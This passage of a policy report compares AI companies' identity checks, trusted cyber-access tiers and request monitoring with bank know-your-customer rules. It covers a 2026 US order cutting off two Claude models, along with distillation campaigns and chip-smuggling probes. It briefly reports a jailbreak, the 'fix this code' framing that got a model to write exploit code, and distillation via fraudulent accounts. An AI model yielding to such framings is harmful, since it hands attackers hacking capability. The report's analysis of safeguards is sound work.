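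### The customer's papers

OpenAI introduced identity checks for organizations in April 2025. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that organizations that passed got access to advanced models and extra features on OpenAI's developer platform, and that each identity document could verify only one organization. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* says the current process can include a business check and an identity check. For the business check, the organization gives its legal name, address and, if asked, a tax or registration number, which OpenAI may compare with official registers. For the identity check, a person photographs an original document from a supported country and may have to take a selfie.

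A customer who fails verification keeps its existing access, but OpenAI will not explain the decision or let staff override it. The customer can retry or appeal only if the notice offers this. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that the verification had locked because the document-reading software expected another language. The user was told that support could not allow a second attempt.

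Anthropic began checking identities in April 2026 through an outside company, Persona Identities. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that users may face a check when they try to use certain capabilities or during routine "integrity checks". Users must show a physical government-issued photo ID, such as a passport, driver's license or national identity card, and may be asked for a live selfie. Scans, digital licenses and student cards are not accepted. Someone verifying an organization must also supply its legal name, address and registration number.

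These checks rely on the host government's identity documents as much as a bank's checks do. The selfie makes it harder to use a stolen passport, since the face has to match, but it does not expose a genuine passport issued in a false name or someone paid to pass the check for the real customer.

A user whose photograph is blurry can try again, and can fill in a help form if the attempts run out. A user whom Anthropic bans after the check can appeal to its Safeguards team. In June Anthropic listed four common grounds for such bans: repeated policy violations, opening the account from an unsupported location, breaking the terms of service, and being under 18. The current version mentions only violations of its policies and terms. TMTPost reports that a Chinese user who had prepared for a ban over location lost the account after more than a year because Anthropic's system had judged the user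 to be under 18.

Business customers are also covered by Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, under which Anthropic can suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that the customer or one of its users has broken the rules. Anthropic accepts no liability for the losses that follow. The two sides must try to settle the dispute for 45 days before either can go to arbitration in San Francisco, or in Dublin for European customers. This process is of little use to a start-up in Nairobi with a $200 monthly bill.

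In October 2026 users complained on Reddit, X and Telegram that Anthropic had blocked them after they showed Russian documents, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026). One was a paying subscriber in New Zealand, a supported country, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason. Among Chinese passport holders who spoke to EconoTimes, one passed a review on October 31 but lost the account after a second review on November 12, while others kept theirs. Anthropic had published no totals by then, so these complaints cannot show how often a passport alone leads to a ban.

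If passports do cause bans, the check is based on the wrong fact, because both companies' lists are based on customers' location and a passport shows only citizenship. OpenAI partly avoids this problem by accepting residence permits. A Russian engineer in Berlin can show a German permit, so German officials vouch for the engineer instead of Russian ones.

### Trusted-access programs

Customers must submit a further application to use the most dangerous capabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI block ordinary customers from much cyber work, such as writing code to exploit software flaws, and relax the blocks for customers they have vetted.

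OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber began in February 2026 with an automated identity check and later expanded into several tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI now calls it Daybreak. Anthropic first gave selected organizations a stronger model for finding software flaws through Project Glasswing. It has now moved them into the top tier of a larger scheme, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

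| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws | Identity or business check, description of the work |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations, up to 75 users | Writing exploits, authorized break-in tests | Also proof of a testing record, and stricter account security |
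| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations, up to 25 users | Tests of power grids, flight systems and bank transfers | Also an in-depth review with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Fewer refusals on some models for defensive work | Identity check; individuals also need a hardware key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organizations | Specialized cyber models, exploit work | Stronger verification, with separate approval for the newest cyber model |

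Anthropic keeps its usual biology safeguards in place for all customers it approves for cyber work. OpenAI opened a separate program for vetted life-science researchers when it released GPT-5 in August 2025.

Red Team Access relies less on the applicant's government than the other checks do. A testing firm can offer a recent credit in the public catalogue of software flaws (CVE), which a corrupt registry clerk can't supply. It can instead offer membership of an international association of incident-response teams or accreditation from an industry body. Anthropic asks for links it can check independently and says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. A smaller firm without these credentials needs two certified testers, a redacted contract, report or client reference, and a business registration at least a year old, which a corrupt clerk can supply.

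This evidence shows that a firm is skilled but reveals little about whom it works for. A contractor like i-Soon, which hacked for China's security ministries, might have staff who had reported flaws honestly for years. Anthropic therefore also considers the applicant's legal environment, the risk that someone could divert the capability, and the risk that someone could compel the applicant to hand over access. It is more cautious with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These checks resemble banks' checks for country risk and customer risk, but applicants to Anthropic have no published rating like FATF's to read or contest.

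Anthropic's refusals are usually not final, and applicants can try again after seven days. An applicant who qualifies for a lower tier gets that access while staff review the rest of the application. Anthropic aims to answer Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team Access applications in two weeks, though demand has been slowing Red Team decisions. It can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion.

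OpenAI is less forgiving. It says that its support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it, and that Daybreak is not available in every region. After finding a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected individual accounts, apologized, and told the users to apply again under the current rules, with no guarantee of approval.

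Both companies also restrict how customers sign in. Individuals in Daybreak need a physical security key whose secret code nobody can copy to another device. Anthropic's Defense Access allows API keys (the long passwords that programs use) only until December 15, 2026, and customers must replace them every seven days. Criminals already steal AI access keys, and these rules make it harder to steal or sell an approved account. But a member could still share access with nearby police by handing over the security key.

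### Customers of customers

Nested access lets people use an AI company's models without dealing with the company directly. For example, a developer in Jakarta might build a homework app on Claude's API, and the pupils who use it would have no account with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell AI companies' models through their own cloud marketplaces, where the customer signs up with the cloud company. Resellers sell access on too, with or without permission.

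Anthropic's commercial terms let customers build products for their own users but forbid resale without its approval. The developer in Jakarta is responsible for everything that happens under its account, and the list of supported countries applies to both the developer and the pupils. The developer must cooperate if Anthropic asks to verify its identity or how it uses the service, but the terms do not require it to collect pupils' names or check their passports.

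| | Respondent bank | App built on an API | Unapproved reseller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must identify the final user? | The bank, by national law | Nobody, under Anthropic's general terms | Nobody |
| Who supervises the middleman? | A bank regulator | The AI company, by contract | Nobody |
| What does the company at the top see? | Names and amounts | The requests, usually without names | Many buyers' requests under one account |

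On paper, checks on an app's users are weaker than those in correspondent banking, where a bank has at least checked the final customer. An AI company usually learns of misuse by an app's users only after it has started. It can then ask the developer to remove the offender, or suspend the developer, which also cuts off innocent users, such as pupils using a tutoring app in Jakarta.

The trusted-access programs are much stricter. OpenAI bans Daybreak members from reselling access, passing it on to others or building it into products for outsiders. It has a separate partner program for work that reaches customers. Anthropic allows only internal use unless it approves a particular service. It may approve a service in which the member's own staff run the model and the client receives a finished report, or a defensive product whose users can't give the model instructions or see its raw answers.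 It is not yet accepting products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

Cloud customers who want these capabilities must also go to Anthropic directly. They link their Amazon, Google or Microsoft account to an Anthropic account, run a command to prove they control the cloud account, and then go through the same vetting as everyone else. As with the largest chip renters, this is practical because few customers need it.

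### What the seller can see

An AI company has one advantage over a bank, because it sees the customer's request itself. The New York bank cannot tell whether the Cusco dealer's pumps exist. But if a customer who registered as a dentist asks for code to shut down a water plant, the AI company can treat the request as evidence without needing a foreign official to confirm it.

Software screens requests as they arrive. When OpenAI's system finds a request too risky, it may refuse it, slow it down or send it to another model. This happens even to approved Daybreak members, who can send the details to support if they think the system has blocked honest work. Anthropic also wants people to review what the software flags, so its Cyber Verification Program normally requires customers to let the company keep their data. Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet support this human review, so Anthropic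 admits only Bedrock customers who have an exemption from data retention.

Exemptions limit the advantage of storing requests. Some organizations, often ones with secrets to protect, have agreements under which Anthropic stores none of their requests. Software can still screen a request as it passes through, but investigators who become suspicious a month later have no stored requests to review. Anthropic plans a compromise, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, that would let eligible customers keep the stored data in cloud systems they control. This would better protect a hospital's records, for example, but it would be a weak safeguard if the customer itself were under investigation.

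Customers can also disguise their requests, as the Chinese hackers did with Claude Code in 2025, and nested access makes this easier. If 10,000 users of one app share an account, an attacker's requests are mixed with everyone else's, and the AI company can't tell which requests came from the same user unless the app labels each user's traffic.

### Surveillance and stored identity data

The same visibility alarms privacy advocates once the company knows who owns an account. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* points out that people used to be able to use chatbots under pseudonyms. It adds that Anthropic's July 2026 privacy policy covers facial geometry templates, which are measurements of a face taken from the selfie and which Illinois law treats as biometric data. If this data is stolen, a person can't change their face the way they would change a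 password.

Much of the criticism concerns Persona, which verifies IDs for Anthropic. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that users have objected to how long Persona keeps data and to its ties with Peter Thiel, who has invested in both companies. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* cites a Government Accountability Office warning about a few vendors accumulating identity data. It also notes that Wisconsin's governor vetoed an age-verification bill in April 2026 over similar privacy risks.

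Anthropic says it uses identity data only to confirm who users are and to meet its legal and safety obligations, and does not train models on it. Persona holds the images, and its contract limits what it may do with them. Anthropic can look at them, such as to decide an appeal, but does not copy them to its own systems. A spokesperson, Michael Aciman, told reporters in June that the new policy affected only a small subset of users, whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal. For an innocent user, showing a passport may well be better than losing the account.

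These promises restrain Anthropic and Persona but cannot rule out a breach, and Anthropic says it will hand over the data if the law requires. Its claim to collect only the minimum is also questionable, because it refuses digital licenses. Some of these can confirm a name and date of birth without revealing the holder's address, and carry the issuer's electronic signature, which is harder to forge than a plastic card. Accepting them would answer part of the privacy complaint, although the government that issued the license would still be vouching for the customer.

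Users who dislike the checks, or fail them, can go elsewhere. The co-founder of a Beijing start-up lost access to Claude Code shortly after Anthropic announced its identity policy, and was using OpenAI's Codex within days, The Information reported. Codex was also off limits to customers in China but did not ask for identification at the time. Chinese companies offer their own models, and the Chinese government seems unlikely to restrict foreigners' use of them soon. The AI export controls that China's commerce ministry proposed in October 2026 would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, AsiaOne reported.

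## What happened when the US barred foreigners from two AI models?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable has safeguards that block most hacking work and went on general sale. Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of vetted partners in Project Glasswing. Three days after the release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreigners' access to both models. Within hours, the company switched them off worldwide, including for Americans. According to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026), the order was the first export control on specific AI models.

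### The letter of June 12

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from two of its models, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Lutnick gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

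The US imposed the order through an "is informed" letter, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* Such a letter lets BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, privately tell one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as exporting it to that person's home country, so the order covered a German engineer in San Francisco but not permanent residents.

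Commerce cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology and a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The regulation fits the order badly because the order also covered Britain and Japan. Anthropic already refused customers in Russia, China and Venezuela, so an order limited to those three countries would have changed little on paper.

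Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had gotten Fable to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the letter followed about a day later. Amazon invests in Anthropic, hosts its models and competes with it.

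### Why Americans lost access too

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

A provider can usually guess a user's location from their internet connection, but the order was about citizenship. It allowed an American on holiday in Paris to use Fable but barred a French student in Texas. Anthropic had begun identity checks in April, but only for some users, and it accepted driver's licenses, which usually do not show citizenship. Even a French passport would not have shown whether the order barred its holder, who might be a permanent resident of the United States.

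Business accounts were harder still. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an alert from a law firm, points out that requests also reach a model through companies' internal tools, automated agents and products built on the API. Anthropic may see only that a request came from a software firm in Ohio. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of the people in such firms are foreign nationals, spread at random. The chance that a team of 20 includes none of them is

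0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

so about 64 percent of such teams would include at least one. For teams of 50 the figure is 92 percent. Anthropic could not have cleared a team without asking its employer about every member, and the employer would have had to ask about any outsiders using its products.

Anthropic could in theory have blocked everyone except customers who had proved they were Americans or permanent residents. On that Friday evening it had proof for almost nobody, so this would have been nearly the same as a shutdown. It could perhaps have readmitted customers over the next two weeks as they proved their status. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that closing the models to everyone may also have served a political purpose, since it made the order hurt Americans.

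### How access came back

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Release | General public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | Commerce order | None | None |
| June 26 | Exemption for listed organizations | None | Some US organizations |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls | None until the next day | Some US organizations |
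| July 1 | Fable returns | General public | Approved organizations |

In his letter of June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos to a list of named organizations "and their foreign national employees", and he exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff. This removed the need to sort staff by nationality. Commerce had vetted the organizations and left them responsible for their staff, much as a correspondent bank vets a respondent bank and leaves it to vet its own customers.

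Fable became available again after Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases and sends the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic also committed to giving government testers earlier access to powerful models, reporting serious jailbreaks quickly, providing staff and computing power for joint research, and working toward a voluntary industry standard. None of these commitments concerns a customer's nationality. Commerce had restricted the models by nationality, but it relented after Anthropic changed how Fable responds to all users.

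### Was the order justified?

The administration's case comes mainly from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports his claim that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyberweapon usable. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort when it refused. Anthropic disputes this and says it got a 90-minute ultimatum and no technical details, according to Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations.

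Anthropic had made the government's argument easier by presenting Mythos as too dangerous to release widely and warning that Fable could cause serious damage without its safeguards. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn 2026), the security researcher Peter Girnus says that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. Speed also matters, because a working jailbreak can spread online within hours and a slow official inquiry would be no use against it.

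But this jailbreak seems to have been minor. When Anthropic tested other models, several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the one exploit. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the research at Anthropic's invitation, found that the researchers had got round a refusal by asking Fable to "fix this code", a request defenders make every day, Rostoum reports. Anthropic has an interest in these results, but Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who reviewed an analysis of the research, said almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for the order.

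Barring foreigners was also a poor remedy for a jailbreak, because American criminals could have used the same prompt and foreign criminals could have switched to Kimi.

The legal basis is doubtful too. A customer who sends Fable a question receives only an answer, not the model. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat that as a release of technology, since BIS has long classed cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Rozenshtein finds the government's position more plausible, because some answers might be controlled technology, such as information needed to build hacking tools. But that would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters did not work. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority and that losing access threatened Legion's business.

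Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants Congress to set out a fair and transparent process. Rasser proposes a reviewing agency that could order a patch for a narrow jailbreak or limit access to a riskier model. In an emergency, it would check the claim within 72 hours and publish written findings within 30 days. Even section 311, which lets the Treasury take action that can ruin a foreign bank before the bank can reply, requires officials to publish their reasons and weigh the harm to legitimate business. Lutnick's letter did neither, and Anthropic itself made the order public. Bloomberg published the text four days later.

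### The White House and the customer lists

Ten days before the order barring foreigners, President Trump had set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give officials up to 30 days to test powerful models before release. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) notes that the executive order creating the scheme had explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing.

On June 26 OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the administration had approved, about 20 at first. The administration had requested the limit, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI said the model did not cross the company's risk threshold and that government approval of customers should not become the long-term default. It expected a wider release within weeks. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, objected that political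 appointees were choosing who got the newest models, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

By mid-July the practice had spread. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report, based on two people familiar with the matter, that the partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak needed government approval under a program called Gold Eagle. The White House said participation was voluntary. That may be legally true, but a developer that had watched a rival lose its two best products in one evening had a strong reason to take part.

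As of late 2026, the public in supported countries can use Fable again. The government's role is clearest in its review of applicants to Anthropic's highest cyber tier. The Commerce Department dropped its license requirement without settling whether it had the power to impose it, so foreign customers cannot rule out another letter restoring it.

### How foreign customers and governments reacted

Allied governments objected mainly to being treated as a threat. The European Commission said such measures should not discriminate against partners, and its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed overreliance on certain models. At the G7 summit in Evian, President Macron sought a way for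 Europeans to get the strongest models through "trusted partners", Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reported. He was in effect asking for tiered access instead of a nationality ban.

The ban threatened security work in allied countries. Anthropic had earlier given 200 institutions in 15 countries a preview of Mythos to look for weaknesses, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026). Their access remained uncertain after the controls ended. On July 2, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the administration was still keeping allies from the most powerful models and that Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners.

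Many politicians called for domestic models. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, quotes politicians from France, Finland, Germany and Britain, and reports that many reactions focused on Mistral, the French company that is Europe's strongest AI developer. Mistral was reportedly in talks to raise $3.5 billion. The EU had proposed a plan to triple its data-center capacity nine days before the order, so the events of June strengthened an existing policy. Sandra Wachter of Oxford University doubted that Europe should try to match American systems and argued for smaller models that need less computing power.

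There is much less evidence that customers left. Eighteen days is a short time to rebuild a product on another company's model, and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were still on sale. The loss may come later and less visibly, when a foreign hospital or ministry next chooses a supplier. Rasser worries that such customers will pick Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as capable. They can now also consider the risk of another cutoff when comparing suppliers.

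### How far it resembles de-risking

A bank that de-risks a country acts out of its own caution and is often glad to lose the accounts, whereas Anthropic acted under a government order and wanted its customers back. Access also returned much faster, the day after one official signed a letter, while a country that has lost its correspondent banks has to win them back one at a time.

In both cases, a company gives up lawful customers because it is too hard to tell them apart from the others. In the model, a bank leaves a market when the checks and expected fines cost more than the revenue. Anthropic could not do the checks that Friday, and every foreign user was a possible violation. It gave up all the revenue from both models, however large, because it had no way to keep only the lawful part.

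How far the harm spreads depends on how easily the seller can separate barred customers from the rest. A bank can stop serving Somalia without affecting its other customers because it knows who sends money there. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from its other users, so American firms and officials lost the models too, which probably helped to end the shutdown. If AI companies verify every user's nationality, the next such order could shut out foreigners alone, and the US government would have less reason to lift it quickly.

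## Do customer checks stop people whose government helps them?

Checking every user's passport might have let Anthropic keep serving Americans in June 2026, but it would do little against a foreign government's agents, because that government issues their passports. It is hard to measure how often customer checks stop such people, since a seller knows only about the impostors it catches. The three political scientists who asked company-formation firms for untraceable companies avoided this problem by using false identities themselves.

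### Thousands of requests for an anonymous company

Many front companies start with an email to a firm that registers companies for clients. Under FATF's standards, someone should record the real owner at this point. For their 2012 paper *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether these firms do so. They sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms in 182 countries.

The researchers invented some consultants from low-risk countries such as Norway. Others worked in government procurement in countries with a reputation for corruption, and a third group came from countries that a firm might associate with terrorism and worked for charities in Saudi Arabia. The researchers also varied the message, for instance by mentioning the international rules or offering extra money for confidentiality. They assigned the versions at random, so they could attribute consistent differences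 in the replies to differences between the versions.

Of the firms that replied, 22 percent asked for no identity documents. Firms replied to the apparent terrorist financiers less often and offered them anonymity less often. They also replied to the apparently corrupt officials less often, but the firms that did reply were less likely than usual to demand certified documents. Telling firms about the rules did not make them more careful, even when the email mentioned penalties. Offering them more money made them much less careful.

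*Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) analyzed 1,639 firms in 176 countries and found that, contrary to their reputation, firms in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, followed the rules significantly less often than firms elsewhere. In the 2012 paper, a customer had to approach about 8 firms in a rich country to get one offer of an untraceable company, compared with about 12 in a developing country and about 25 in a tax haven.

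Even the tax havens look less reassuring once a customer can keep trying. If each firm decides independently, the chance that at least one of 20 firms makes an offer is

1 − (7/8)²⁰ ≈ 0.93 in a rich country

1 − (24/25)²⁰ ≈ 0.56 in a tax haven

A seller that trusts a company because of where it is registered relies on the strictness of the least careful firm in that country. The customer also chooses the country, so an agent of a sheltering state can register a company elsewhere. This is a strong argument against judging a company's honesty by where it is registered.

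The emails measured only what firms offered, and some firms might have demanded documents before finishing the job. But the invented consultants had no government helping them, so a firm that insisted on a passport would have stopped them. An applicant with a state's help could have sent a genuine passport.

### The same test on banks

For *Banking Bad?* (2025), Findley, Nielson and Sharman set up a dozen real companies around the world and asked banks to open accounts for them. They varied how risky the customer looked and how much business it promised. Banks reacted only slightly to risk linked to a country, and barely to the promise of more revenue.

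The researchers think this offers some support for the idea that rules, norms or concern for reputation restrain banks more than profit calculations do. Company-formation firms, by contrast, relaxed their checks when a customer offered to pay extra. Supervision may explain part of the gap, since banks have examiners and can lose their licenses. Resellers of AI access have neither examiners nor licenses, so they will probably behave more like the company-formation firms.

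The small effect of country also matters for a seller that uses country ratings, as banks have for decades. A front company could still improve its chances of passing by registering in a respectable country. A rating based on where the owners live would be harder to evade, but the seller has to identify the owners first.

### Claude's answers as training data

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, is an ordinary way for AI companies to make smaller versions of their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

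| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says linked the accounts to the company |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronized traffic, shared payment methods, and request data that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request data, shared infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

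The companies got access through resellers, which ran networks of accounts on Anthropic's own service and on cloud platforms. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place. The average across all the accounts was only about 670 exchanges, which one busy programmer could reach, so per-account limits would have caught little.

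The February case is a poor test of identity document checks, because Anthropic did not start them until April. The company says people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited its programs for students, security researchers and start-ups, and that it has since tightened verification for all three.

None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. Fortune (2026) described a dispute over what separates illicit copying from standard industry practice. Anthropic itself agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That weakens its moral complaint but has no bearing on whether the accounts were fraudulent.

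Tighter checks did not end the practice. According to a Ukrainian news item by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*, Anthropic reported in September almost 200 million exchanges in five campaigns and attributed 151 million of them, between May and July, to Alibaba. Alibaba's share was about 1.6 million a day, when Anthropic already banned Chinese-owned customers and checked some users' identities. The larger total may partly reflect better detection. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the campaigns used stolen credit cards and API keys, and that some of the data came from resellers who sold transcripts of their own users' conversations. Customer checks cannot stop a company from buying transcripts, because buying them does not make it Anthropic's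 customer.

Other American companies have made similar complaints. OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen signs of distillation by DeepSeek. In February 2026 it told a congressional committee that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had used third-party routers to hide where their requests came from. Google's threat researchers reported a campaign that month of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at copying Gemini's reasoning. They attributed such attempts to private companies and researchers around the world, and said they had seen none by state hacking groups.

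### Did Beijing shield the companies?

The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting data from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness" (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026).

The advisory contains at least one error. The agencies say DeepSeek collected training data between late 2024 and mid-2025, but they list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models it copied, and those came out in August and September 2025. The error does not clear DeepSeek, which OpenAI and Anthropic also accuse, but it calls for caution about the agencies' claim about what Chinese officials knew, which is harder to check.

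Awareness is only the first condition for calling a government a sheltering state. China could act, since its police can reach Alibaba's offices, and it benefits from a stronger AI industry. But neither Anthropic in February nor the agencies in their summary described asking Beijing for help, so it is unclear how Beijing would have answered. A request about stolen credit cards would be a better test than one about Anthropic's terms of service, since using stolen cards is a crime in China too.

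The published evidence does not show that Beijing helped the companies, though it may have known what they were doing. Nothing Anthropic described in February required an official's help, such as a false registry entry or a passport in an invented name. The companies got past Anthropic's checks by using resellers and false accounts, which any well-funded private company could have arranged.

### Megaspeed

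Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company whose owner gave an interior design firm's address, has drawn suspicion for renting out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers to customers that included Chinese companies. Such rentals were generally lawful until the November 2026 rule on data centers. Investigators also want to know whether Megaspeed sent restricted chips on to China, which would have been illegal even before the rule.

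The Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department published a timeline on November 17. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring for chip smuggling turned up suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month, American agents joined Singapore's officials in inspecting the premises and interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The two departments announced no charges.

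The handover is disputed. Yam News, a Taiwanese site, relays a New York Times report that Commerce stopped its inquiry and passed it on after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted investigators, citing the approval of senior Commerce officials. Commerce officials say the senior officials neither interfered nor told investigators to share information with Nvidia.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said officials took Alice Huang in for investigation but released her because they had no basis for prosecution, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). They are still investigating whether Megaspeed broke Singapore's laws. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that both countries have widened their inquiries and that a Chinese national faces charges over 917 allegedly smuggled servers.

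Washington will normally refuse licenses to supply Megaspeed and the six other firms it blacklisted in November. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule contains no finding that any diversion took place. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly a subsidiary of Alibaba, which says Apex never diverted restricted chips.

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12 after revelations of extramarital affairs, including one with Alice Huang, whom American authorities suspect of spying for China, according to CNA's *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026). The board voted unanimously to reinstate him 11 days later, saying that information from the US government had left it confident he was not a security risk, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*. AsiaOne reported that President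 Trump had pressed for his return. A shareholder has sued Nvidia's directors and officers over statements about Megaspeed.

| Claim | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Megaspeed was a major buyer of Nvidia's chips | Established |
| Megaspeed is under criminal investigation in the United States | Established, with no charges announced |
| Megaspeed sent restricted chips to China | Alleged; the company denies breaking the law |
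| Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence | Alleged; Beijing denies it |
| A government shielded Megaspeed | Not established |

Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A count could show whether the chips are in the data centers. It would be more convincing if the investigators chose the sites and compared the serial numbers with Nvidia's sales records.

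### Which checks still work when the papers are genuine?

A government can help a customer defeat a check only by supplying what the seller asks for. It has much less control over the traces the customer leaves with foreign companies.

| Check | What a helpful government can supply | What may still expose the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and registry papers | Genuine documents for a front company | A recent founding date, an implausible address |
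| Ownership tracing | A paid stand-in as owner | Directors, staff or addresses shared with another firm |
| Payment trail | Money from an ordinary local bank | One payer behind many accounts |
| Usage patterns | Staff to spread the work out | The volume, timing and content of requests |
| Information shared between sellers | A separate front for each seller | The same traces at several companies |

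Ownership tracing works best when the seller looks outside the customer's own documents. A banking case shows the risk of asking the customer instead. In 2012 and 2013, Reuters reported links between the Chinese telecoms company Huawei and Skycom, a Hong Kong firm doing business in Iran. Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, had sat on Skycom's board. When HSBC asked Huawei about the links, Meng told a bank executive that Skycom was a business partner. She admitted in 2021 that Huawei had controlled it.

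In November 2026 a New York jury convicted Huawei and three subsidiaries in a case that included charges of lying to banks and breaking sanctions on Iran (Department of Justice, *Chinese Tech Giant Huawei and Subsidiaries Convicted of Sanctions Violations*, 2026). The verdict came 13 years after Huawei's meeting with HSBC. The reporters had found the useful clue in public records before the bank asked its question.

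Ownership is also worth rechecking after a customer changes its managers. Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025 and has no position there. But CNA's *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) still described her as the controlling shareholder 15 months later.

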